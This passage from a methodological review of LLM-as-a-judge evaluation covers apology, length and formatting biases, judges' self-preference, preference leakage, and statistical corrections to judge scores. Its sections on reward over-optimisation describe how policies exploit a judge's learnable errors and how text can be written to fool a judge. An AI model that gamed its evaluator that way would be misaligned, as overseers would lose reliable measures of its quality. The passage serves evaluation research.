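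Apologies had less effect on the win rates of whole models, probably because many pairs differ enough in safety to decide the verdict anyway. They shifted win rates by 6 for the larger judge and 12 for the smaller one. The effect would matter more when two policies are about equally safe. The study also found that judges that agreed more with humans weren't necessarily more robust, so an agreement rate can't replace this test.

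In the harmlessness results of He and colleagues, seven of the eight methods produced responses averaging 29 to 51 characters, about the length of "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that." (42 characters). These averages suggest that many responses were short refusals, and a judge that rewards apologies could favour the policy that apologises most often. Reading a sample of the responses, or removing apologies before judging, would show whether this affected the ranking.

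A judge prompt can also define refusal by what the response provides. In *Safety Mid-Training*, one prompt counts a response as a refusal only if it explicitly declines and doesn't provide the content. A response that apologises and then explains how to rob a bank therefore counts as an answer. The rule is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how much it reduces the effect of apologies.

### How much the remedies help

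Soumik compared several ways of improving a judge on 400 MT-Bench pairs. "Swap" means judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. "Combined" adds a rubric and written reasoning to the swap. The agreement figures include pairs that people called ties, about a quarter of the total, so they are lower than those of Norman and colleagues.

| Judge | Agreement, basic | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | Length bias, basic | Reasoning | Combined |
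|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

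Swapping raised agreement by 1 to 5 points. Part of the gain comes from ties, which most of these judges declare much less often than people do without swapping. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better, swapping lowered agreement by 2 to 11 points because Soumik counted each new tie as a mistake. A win rate would give half a point for a tie, so the drop on LLMBar isn't a good reason to use a single fixed order when comparing policies.

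The combined method produced the highest agreement for three judges, but it also moved length bias towards longer responses for four of the five. The individual changes are uncertain because there were only 50 length pairs, but researchers who choose a prompt for its agreement rate could end up with a judge that favours padded responses more. Written reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, so most of the preference remained. Soumik recommends converting all responses to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Converting them is more dependable because it removes the formatting differences.

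Using several judges reduces bias only if their biases differ. The average verdict of Soumik's five judges would have a length bias of +0.18, well below Llama's +0.44, because the judges' length biases differ. Its markdown bias would still be +0.53, because all five are biased in the same direction. Feuer and colleagues also found a shared bias towards style, which correlated almost perfectly with the overall score for each of their four judges.

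A majority vote can strengthen a shared bias. If five judges each choose a markdown response over a plain one with the same content 80% of the time, and their choices are independent, the majority chooses the markdown response 94% of the time. Averaging their verdicts would keep the figure at 80%. A panel works better if its members have opposite biases, and testing judges on a small set of padded and reformatted responses before the evaluation can identify such members.

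## Judges that favour their own outputs, and judges used for both training and testing

Testing a judge with padded or reformatted responses detects only the preferences that someone thought to test for. A judge may also have a self-preference, meaning that it favours responses from itself or a related model more than their quality warrants. This distorts a comparison of alignment methods when one policy resembles the judge more than another does. Training a policy on the judge's feedback can make the policy resemble the judge.

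### Separating self-preference from good judgment

Suppose a judge picks its own responses over a weaker model's 80% of the time. If people also pick them 80% of the time, the judge is right, but if people pick them 65% of the time, the judge's rate is 15 percentage points too high. A judge's high rate of picking its own responses is therefore evidence of bias only when compared with an independent measure of which response is better.

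In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge news summaries and found that self-preference correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own text. But a summary has no single correct answer to check against, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference reflected better quality.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks instead. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the analysis kept only the problems on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

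Both figures can be true because they are percentages of different sets. In an invented example, a judge answers 1,000 problems and gets 960 right. It votes for its own answer on 940 of those 960 and on 34 of the 40 it got wrong. About 96.5% of its votes for itself are then correct, even though it votes for itself on 85% of the problems it got wrong. The win rate it gives itself is 97.4%, only 1.4 points above the 96% of problems it answered correctly.

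An answer key doesn't settle why the judge defends its errors. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. For each problem on which judge $J$ gave the worse answer $o_J$, they found another model's answer $o_K$ that was also worse than the reference $o_R$, and calculated

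$$\Delta(x)=P_J(o_J \text{ beats } o_R)-P_J(o_K \text{ beats } o_R).$$

Both probabilities come from the same judge. If it merely struggles with the problem, they should be about equal. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Worse answers | Probability of voting for its own | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
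| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (MATH500) | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths (MATH500) | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 324 | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 2,038 | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

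Over 37,448 pairs, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That average includes many experiments with no excess or a negative one, so it is a poor guide to any particular judge. After the control, more than half of Gemma's apparent bias and about a third of Llama 3.3's remained on the knowledge questions. None remained for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 when Roytburg and colleagues reran Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment. Both judges gave other models' worse summaries a probability of about 67–70%, compared with 47–50% for their own.

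The control depends on how closely the two worse answers match in quality, and one might be nearly right while the other is absurd. When the researchers kept only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, the results were similar but less precise. For open-ended tasks, they took their method from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studied self-preference where no answer key exists. Three language models unrelated to the judge vote on which response in each pair is worse, though these models can share a bias.

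Larger judges tended to favour themselves more in both the Chen and Roytburg experiments. Soumik cites work by Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) that found no strong correlation between self-preference and capability, so size alone is a poor guide. Chen and colleagues also found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control in place the reduction was inconsistent, and Qwen judges tended to favour themselves more.

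### Comparing judges on the same pairs

A round-robin design can test for self-preference without establishing which response is better. Several models answer the same prompts, and each model judges the resulting pairs. Suppose model A prefers its own responses to model B's on 70% of prompts, while model B prefers model A's on 50%. Both judged the same responses, so response quality can't explain the 20-point difference. The difference could come from either judge or both, and it doesn't show which is closer to people's preferences.

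Soumik built 100 pairs of this kind. Llama and GPT-4o each answered 25 questions against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 against Claude Sonnet 4, in random order. Soumik added these to 50 earlier pairs between Gemini and Claude, on which the judges' preferences varied and the judges did not consistently favour their own family. The scores for the new pairs are in the released data but not in the paper. With 25 pairs, a preference score between −1 and +1 is uncertain by about 0.4, so even a fairly large bias could go unnoticed. Soumik also warns that a single judge's score is ambiguous, because a judge may prefer one model's answers because they are better rather than because of bias.

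### Judges that favour their students

A policy can inherit a judge's habits from training text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the same student model on each set of answers, then used the three original models as judges to compare the students.

Their leakage score uses two judges and two students. For each student, it takes the win rate from the judge that wrote its training text, subtracts the average of both judges' win rates for that student, and divides by that average. The score is the mean of the two results. If each student has a win rate of 60% from its own judge and 40% from the other, the score is 20%.

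The researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the training data, using Mistral-7B students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The last column translates each score into win rates for two equally good students:

| Relationship to the test judge | Leakage score | Own judge / other judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training text | 23.6% | 62% / 38% |
| A model trained on the judge's text wrote it | 19.3–22.3% | 60–61% / 39–40% |
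| A model from the same series wrote it | 8.9% | 54% / 46% |
| A model from another series of the family wrote it | 2.8% | 51% / 49% |
| The judge chose between the student's responses (DPO) | 5.2% | 53% / 47% |

The second row matters for anyone using public training data, because the judge's influence passed through an intermediate model almost undiminished. A student can therefore be related to the judge even if the student's developers never used it. The score also rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

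The judges recognised their own students' responses with only 30% to 53% accuracy, roughly what guessing would give. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified which one wrote a response 82.4% of the time. The students therefore had recognisable habits, which a judge could favour without identifying the author. In a separate test, rewriting responses to remove their style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

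The leakage score measures only disagreement between judges. If people also like GPT-4o's style, GPT-4o may be right to prefer its student, the model trained on its outputs. To address this, Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. They calculated how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student when people preferred the other response, and subtracted how often it wrongly preferred the other response when people preferred the student. The difference was 17.8 percentage points, so GPT-4 favoured its student more than people did. An adjustment fitted on separate data reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

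### The argument against reusing the training judge

An alignment method may learn from a judge's scores instead of its text. The argument against testing the policy with the same judge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on a judge's scores selects for its errors as well as for quality.
2. The same errors recur when that judge scores the test responses.
3. The measured gain therefore exceeds the true gain.

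Best-of-n selection gives a simple way to examine the argument. Let the training judge's score be $j=h+e$, where $h$ is true quality and $e$ is the judge's error. A different test judge gives $j'=h+e'$. Assume that all these quantities are normally distributed and that the errors are independent of quality. Keeping the highest-scoring of four responses raises $j$ by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The true gain and the gain according to the test judge are

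$$G_{\text{true}}=1.03\,\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_j},\qquad G_{\text{test}}=1.03\,\frac{\sigma_h^2+\operatorname{Cov}(e,e')}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the training judge's scores. Dividing one gain by the other gives

$$\frac{G_{\text{test}}}{G_{\text{true}}}=1+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e,e')}{\sigma_h^2}.$$

The first premise holds whenever the judge's errors vary between responses, because a high score partly reflects quality and partly a favourable error. The second premise determines the covariance, which is largest when the same judge is used for training and testing, and zero when the two judges' errors are unrelated.

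The earlier discussion of agreement gave two sets of variances that fit the correlation of 0.80 between Qwen2-72B-Instruct and GPT-4. Quality has a variance of 0.60 if the judges share errors and 0.80 if they don't. If the same variances apply to responses to one prompt, best-of-four selection gives:

| | Judges share errors | Judges share no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gain according to the training judge | 1.03 | 1.03 |
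| Gain according to a different judge | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| True gain | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Switching judges lowers the measured gain from 1.03 to 0.82 in both cases. This removes all of the exaggeration in the second column but only half in the first. We still can't tell from the judges' scores alone which case applies.

The calculation exaggerates the problem for a trained policy, because it scores the same responses that it selected. A policy learns from some prompts and answers others at test time. An error tied to a recurring feature, such as markdown or an apology, will carry over to the new prompts. An error caused by an accident of wording usually won't. The second premise is therefore true only of errors that a policy can learn to exploit. (People can also write text deliberately to fool a judge.)

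The DPO result in the leakage table measures the learnable part. Each judge chose between pairs of responses, the student trained on those choices, and both judges scored the result. The score of 5.2% means that the judges' win rates for the same student differed by about 5 percentage points. The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. This is evidence that the overlap matters, but it comes from one student model and one pair of judges, with no human verdicts on these students. Methods that repeatedly generate new responses and train on their scores have more opportunity to exploit a judge.

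As with other judge errors, exaggerated gains can change the ranking only when the exaggeration differs between methods, for example when one method is trained on the judge's feedback and another on human labels. Suppose the true gain is 0.62 for the method trained on the judge's feedback and 0.70 for the method trained on human labels. If the judge reports 0.82 for the first and 0.70 for the second, the worse method ranks higher.

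### When more training makes the policy worse

In the normal model, stronger selection always improves true quality, but more slowly than it raises the score. Reward over-optimisation is worse, because true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a small model and scored them with the large one. Because the large model had produced the labels, its score was the true score by definition. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

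They described the true score as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. For best-of-n selection the function was

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the true score peaks at 2 when $d=2$ and is 0 again when $d=4$. A researcher who saw only the small model's score would have no reason to stop at 2. Larger reward models delayed the decline, as did more training data.

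An evaluation that uses the training judge misses the same flaws that the judge missed in training. It can rank a policy optimised past the peak in true quality above one at the peak, so the method that optimises hardest may score highest because it has over-optimised against the judge.

### Which judge the published designs use

| Evaluation | Source of training feedback | Test judge |
|---|---|---|
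| He and colleagues, ablations | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-72B-Instruct |
| He and colleagues, main results | Qwen2-72B-Instruct for seven methods, stored human preferences for one | GPT-4-Turbo |
| InfAlign | Reward model built on PaLM-2 S | Reward model built on PaLM-2 M |

One ablation by He and colleagues reports the mean judge score, which training was designed to raise. Another varies how much of the regularisation keeps the policy close to its starting model. As that share rises from 10% to 80%, responses become shorter and win rates fall. Strong regularisation may prevent useful improvements, or weak regularisation may let the policy exploit Qwen2-72B's preferences, including any for length. The researchers use these results to recommend settings, but the win rates come from the same judge, so they can't be used to decide between the two explanations. Scoring the saved policies with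 GPT-4-Turbo would have been a better test.

Their main results use GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, which removes errors peculiar to Qwen2-72B but not errors the two judges share. Shared errors matter most when comparing DPO trained on stored human preferences with DPO trained on Qwen2-72B's fresh judgments. The version trained on Qwen2-72B's judgments had a win rate 11 points higher on TL;DR and 8 points higher on helpfulness. He and colleagues attribute the advantage of such methods to collecting new responses during training. That may be right, but the source of the preferences changed too, and GPT-4-Turbo may agree with Qwen2-72B where people don't. An extra run with human preferences on fresh responses would separate these two explanations.

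A different company's judge isn't necessarily independent. In the leakage experiment, the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7% for the two student models), while pairs that included Gemini scored 16% to 28%. Perhaps only Gemini strongly favoured its own students. But GPT-4o and Llama may also have similar preferences, in which case replacing one with the other would hide the bias without removing it.

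*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model from the same family as the policy as its judge. The method prepares a policy for a particular way of generating answers, such as best-of-n. It replaces each response's reward with the share of 100 responses from the starting model that it beats. Once a response beats all 100, a higher reward makes no difference, which may reduce the incentive to exploit the reward model.

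For training, they fitted a reward model built on PaLM-2 S to the Anthropic and TL;DR preferences. For testing, they used scores from the larger PaLM-2 M, trained on the same datasets, and called them "true rewards". By these scores, their method improved best-of-four win rates over the best competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries.

The design resembles that of Gao and colleagues, except that the larger model didn't produce the labels. It is therefore a second estimate of human preferences and can be wrong. It matched the human choice on 77.7% of helpfulness pairs, 77.0% of harmlessness pairs and 76.4% of summary pairs. Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that people often agree with each other on less than 77% of such pairs. That supports the larger model's accuracy but doesn't show that it is independent of the other reward model. If annotators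 often preferred confident answers with invented facts, both reward models could learn to prefer such answers.

The best available evidence on sibling models is the same-series row of the leakage table, where GPT-4-Turbo judged students of GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%, so more than a third remained. The students had copied text instead of optimising a reward, so the proportion could be quite different for InfAlign. PaLM-2 M also shares its preference data with the smaller model, which probably increases the overlap. The lower score of 2.8% for another series may partly reflect the use of older models as judges, since a weak judge with noisy verdicts would also produce a low score.

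InfAlign's advantage may still be real. If every method exploited the PaLM-2 S model to a similar extent, much of the shared error would cancel. If InfAlign exploited it less, as its design intends, the overlap would understate its advantage. But a larger model from the same family, trained on the same labels, isn't independent enough to settle a difference of a few percentage points without human labels.

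Researchers can estimate how much the two judges' errors overlap by using pairs that people have also judged. Suppose the training judge and the test judge each match the human choice on 77% of pairs. Both would be wrong on about 5% of pairs (0.23 × 0.23) if their errors were independent, and on 23% if they made exactly the same errors. Part of any excess over 5% comes from the labels, because two excellent judges will both disagree with an annotator who had an unusual opinion. Collecting several labels per pair reduces this problem. The pairs should include responses from the finished policies, since training may have made shared errors more common there than in the original dataset.

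## Correcting an average judge score with human labels

Human labels on a small set of responses can correct the judge's average score as well as reveal its errors. The simplest case is a yes/no verdict, such as whether a response is harmless or beats the reference. The target is $\theta$, the share of responses that people accept. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that it accepts a response that people accept, and its specificity $q_0$ is the probability that it rejects one that people reject.

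### How judge error changes a rate

The judge accepts a fraction $q_1$ of the acceptable responses and wrongly accepts a fraction $1-q_0$ of the others. If $\hat p$ is the share of test responses that it accepts, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0).$$

Here are three methods scored by a judge that accepts too many bad responses:

| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge's rate |
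|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Method C | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The judge has the same error rates for A and B, and it shrinks the 10-point gap between them to 6 points. Error rates that are the same for every method multiply each difference by $J=q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. The better method still ranks first as long as $J$ is positive, but a gap that shrinks to 60% of its size takes almost three times as many prompts to detect.

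Comparing methods cancels a constant error in numerical scores, but not the effect of constant error rates in yes/no verdicts. A lenient judge raises a method's pass rate only by accepting bad responses, and a better method has fewer of them, so leniency raises its rate less.

Method C is no better than A, but its style makes the judge miss more of its bad responses. This differential error gives C a 5-point lead in average judge score. As described earlier, length, formatting and membership in the judge's model family can all have this effect.

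Differential error can also arise when the judge has no preference for a style. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that answers each question itself and accepts a response if it matches. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Policy A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and policy B gets those 80 and 10 more. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, it accepts only wrong answers. It therefore accepts 95 of A's answers and 90 of B's, so the better policy ranks lower. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B as such a judge to rank ten leading models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the order changed considerably even though the judge was right on 79% of the questions. A simulated judge that was right on only 60% of the questions, but chose its wrong answers at random, left the ranking almost unchanged.

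### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, solving the equation above for $\theta$ removes the bias:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models, estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labeled. People accepted $m_1$ of these responses and rejected $m_0$.

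The corrected estimate depends on three estimated numbers, so its confidence interval has to include the uncertainty of all three. A small change in $\hat p$ changes $\hat\theta$ by $1/J$ times as much. For $q_0$ the factor is $(1-\theta)/J$, and for $q_1$ it is $-\theta/J$. Squaring these factors and multiplying each by the variance of the corresponding estimate gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

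Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 test responses, and 100 calibration responses of each kind give a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected rate is $(0.60+0.70-1)/0.6=0.50$. The terms in the brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on 1,000 test responses | 0.000240 | 24% |
| Specificity, from 100 rejected responses | 0.000525 | 53% |
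| Sensitivity, from 100 accepted responses | 0.000225 | 23% |

They add up to 0.00099. Taking the square root and dividing by $J$ gives a standard error of 0.052, so the 95% interval is 0.50 ± 0.10. The uncorrected interval, 0.60 ± 0.03, is much narrower but doesn't contain the true rate.

With small calibration sets, this formula can produce intervals that are too narrow, so Lee, Zeng and colleagues add one success and one failure to each calibration count and about two of each to the test count. They then recalculate everything and shift the interval's centre slightly. In this example the interval becomes 0.39 to 0.60, almost the same as before. The adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time in simulations with the same sample sizes and error rates, which covered 21 true rates with 10,000 evaluations at each. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true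 rate, except near the one rate at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

### Calibration-set size and allocation

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the calibration set. Unlimited judge verdicts would only narrow the interval from ±0.10 to ±0.09, while doubling the calibration set would narrow it to ±0.08.

It also matters how the labels divide between accepted and rejected responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend

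$$m_0\approx\left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}\;m_1,$$

with the error rates estimated from a pilot set of perhaps ten responses of each kind. The rule assigns more labels to the kind of response that is more common in the test set, and to the kind that the judge gets wrong more often. In the example it suggests 107 rejected and 93 accepted responses, which hardly differs from an equal split. If the true rate were 0.20, the judge's rate would be 0.42 and the rule would suggest 141 and 59, narrowing the interval from ±0.13 to ±0.12.

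Researchers can't freely choose this split, because they don't know whether people accept a response until someone has labeled it. If 90% of a policy's responses are harmless, finding 100 harmful ones takes about 1,000 labels. Labeling only the responses that the judge rejected would leave out the harmful ones it missed and make the specificity look far too high. Random sampling avoids this problem, and so do existing datasets with known labels, provided the judge makes the same errors on them.

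### Correcting numerical scores

For scores from 1 to 10, the same approach would need the probability of each judge score given each human score. This is a ten-by-ten table with 90 free parameters, and a few hundred labels are too few to estimate them well.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a smaller version with six grades and a judge that avoided the extremes. The corrected share of each grade was much closer to the truth than the judge's raw share. For example, the judge gave the fourth grade to about 312 of 1,000 items when the true number was 250, and the corrected estimate was 265. But the average grade hardly needed correcting, since it works out at 3.55 for both the true grades and the judge's, and 3.57 after correction. The two averages matched because the true grades were centred near the middle of the scale, so the judge's errors in the two directions cancelled. If a policy's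 true grades were mostly high, this judge's average would be too low.

When only the average matters, prediction-powered inference is simpler. It takes the judge's average over the test set and adds the average gap between human and judge scores on the calibration set:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}j(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[h(x_k,y_k)-j(x_k,y_k)\big].$$

If the judge averages 7.4 on the test set and is 0.6 points too generous on the calibration set, the estimate is 6.8. The judge's bias appears in both terms and cancels, provided both sets are random samples from the same population. If the two sets don't overlap, the variance is

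$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(j)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h-j)}{m}.$$

A judge that scores every response 0.6 points too high adds nothing to the second term, because a few labels are enough to measure a constant error. Errors that vary from response to response make this term large. If they vary enough, the estimate can be less precise than the average of the $m$ human scores alone.

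A weight $\lambda$ solves this problem. Let $\bar h$ be the average human score on the calibration set, and let $\bar j_{\text{test}}$ and $\bar j_{\text{cal}}$ be the judge's averages on the two sets. The weighted estimate is

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar h+\lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{test}}-\bar j_{\text{cal}}).$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the estimate above, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the judge. Dorner and colleagues give the best weight as $\operatorname{Cov}(h,j)/[(1+m/n)\operatorname{Var}(j)]$. The variance is then

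$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{m}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+m/n}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge scores. This is never larger than the variance of the human average, apart from a small cost of estimating the weight. Suppose human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.7. With 200 human scores and 1,000 judge scores, the interval is ±0.21 for the human scores alone, ±0.19 with a weight of 1 and ±0.16 with the best weight.

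The method also works for yes/no verdicts. Here are the intervals for the earlier example, with a true rate of 0.50 and the same 200 human labels each time:

| Estimate | Expected value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, uncorrected | 0.60 | ±0.03 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | ±0.10 |
| Human labels only | 0.50 | ±0.07 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 0.50 | ±0.07 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.50 | ±0.06 |

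The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It discards the direct evidence that people accepted about half of the calibration responses.

To compare two policies, researchers can apply the prediction-powered formula to the difference between their scores on each prompt. People have to score both policies' responses to the calibration prompts. The correction removes only the difference between the judge's errors on the two policies. If the judge scores policy A half a point too high and policy B correctly, A's lead shrinks by half a point. Researchers can choose the weights to make each comparison as precise as possible. However, Dorner and colleagues warn that using different weights for different pairs may put A above B, B above C and C above A.

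*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most uses of this method in model evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier preferences. A researcher who requests extra labels only for pairs that look close needs a method designed for adaptive sampling.

### When the calibration set differs from the test set

Researchers often reuse old labels, so the calibration responses may be better or worse than the test responses. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for this if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The prediction-powered estimate requires the average gap between human and judge scores to stay the same, but this gap usually depends on the share of good responses.

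In the running example the gap is $\theta-(0.6\theta+0.3)=0.4\theta-0.3$. It is −0.10 when people accept half of the responses and −0.20 when they accept a quarter. If the test rate is 0.50 but the calibration rate is 0.25, the prediction-powered estimate will be about $0.60-0.20=0.40$. With the best weight it will be about 0.31, because it then depends more on the calibration set's average. The Rogan-Gladen estimate will still be close to 0.50. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with calibration rates between 0.25 and 0.75.

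This advantage is useful only if the error rates carry over to the new responses, and the experiment by He and colleagues shows that they may not. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 73% of stored TL;DR pairs, and GPT-4-Turbo later gave DAR's summaries a 98.3% win rate against the reference model. If GPT-4-Turbo's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.73, it couldn't report a win rate above 73%, even for a policy that people always preferred. The correction would return $(0.983+0.73-1)/0.46$, or 155%. The judge must therefore behave very differently on DAR's summaries than on the stored pairs, so the stored pairs can't show how many of DAR's reported wins are errors.

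An impossible estimate shows that something is wrong, but a moderate mismatch may produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a likelihood model, and similarly extends it to judges whose accuracy varies across responses. Both approaches help only with differences that researchers have identified. The most dependable solution is to label a random sample of the test responses, which gives both corrections the right calibration set by design.

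### Sharing one calibration set between methods

A paper that compares eight methods would need eight such samples, so there is a strong incentive to label one method's responses and use the error rates for all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what this does to a Rogan-Gladen comparison. Both estimates use the same $\hat q_0$ and $\hat J$, so their difference is

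$$\hat\theta_B-\hat\theta_A=\frac{\hat p_B-\hat p_A}{\hat J}.$$

The correction merely divides the judge's difference by a number. If that number is positive, the ranking can't change. Methods A and C from the first table both have a true rate of 0.50, and the judge puts C ahead by 5 points. Correcting both with A's error rates increases C's lead to 8.3 points. If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the amounts by which the judge's sensitivity and specificity for one method exceed the shared values, the resulting bias is

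$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J},$$

where $\theta$ is that method's true rate and $J$ comes from the shared calibration set. A weak judge has a small $J$ and therefore magnifies any mismatch.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge Mistral Large read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without their final answers, and decided whether it led to the correct one. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared calibration used only labels for Qwen's responses. These are the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

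| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

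Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses and only 75% of Gemma's. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction.

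However, its biology interval missed the true difference. Fiedler attributes the poor biology results to a very weak judge. Chance may also have contributed, because all the biology estimates use the same random division of the questions. With a weak judge, the prediction-powered estimate depends mainly on the human labels, so an unrepresentative calibration set would affect it directly.

Fiedler recommends checking $J$ for each model, and the difference $\Delta J$ between models, before sharing a calibration set. If the interval for $\Delta J$ excludes zero, as it did in biology, the researcher shouldn't share the set. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing. In maths the interval ran from −0.253 to 0.016, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead where there was practically no difference.

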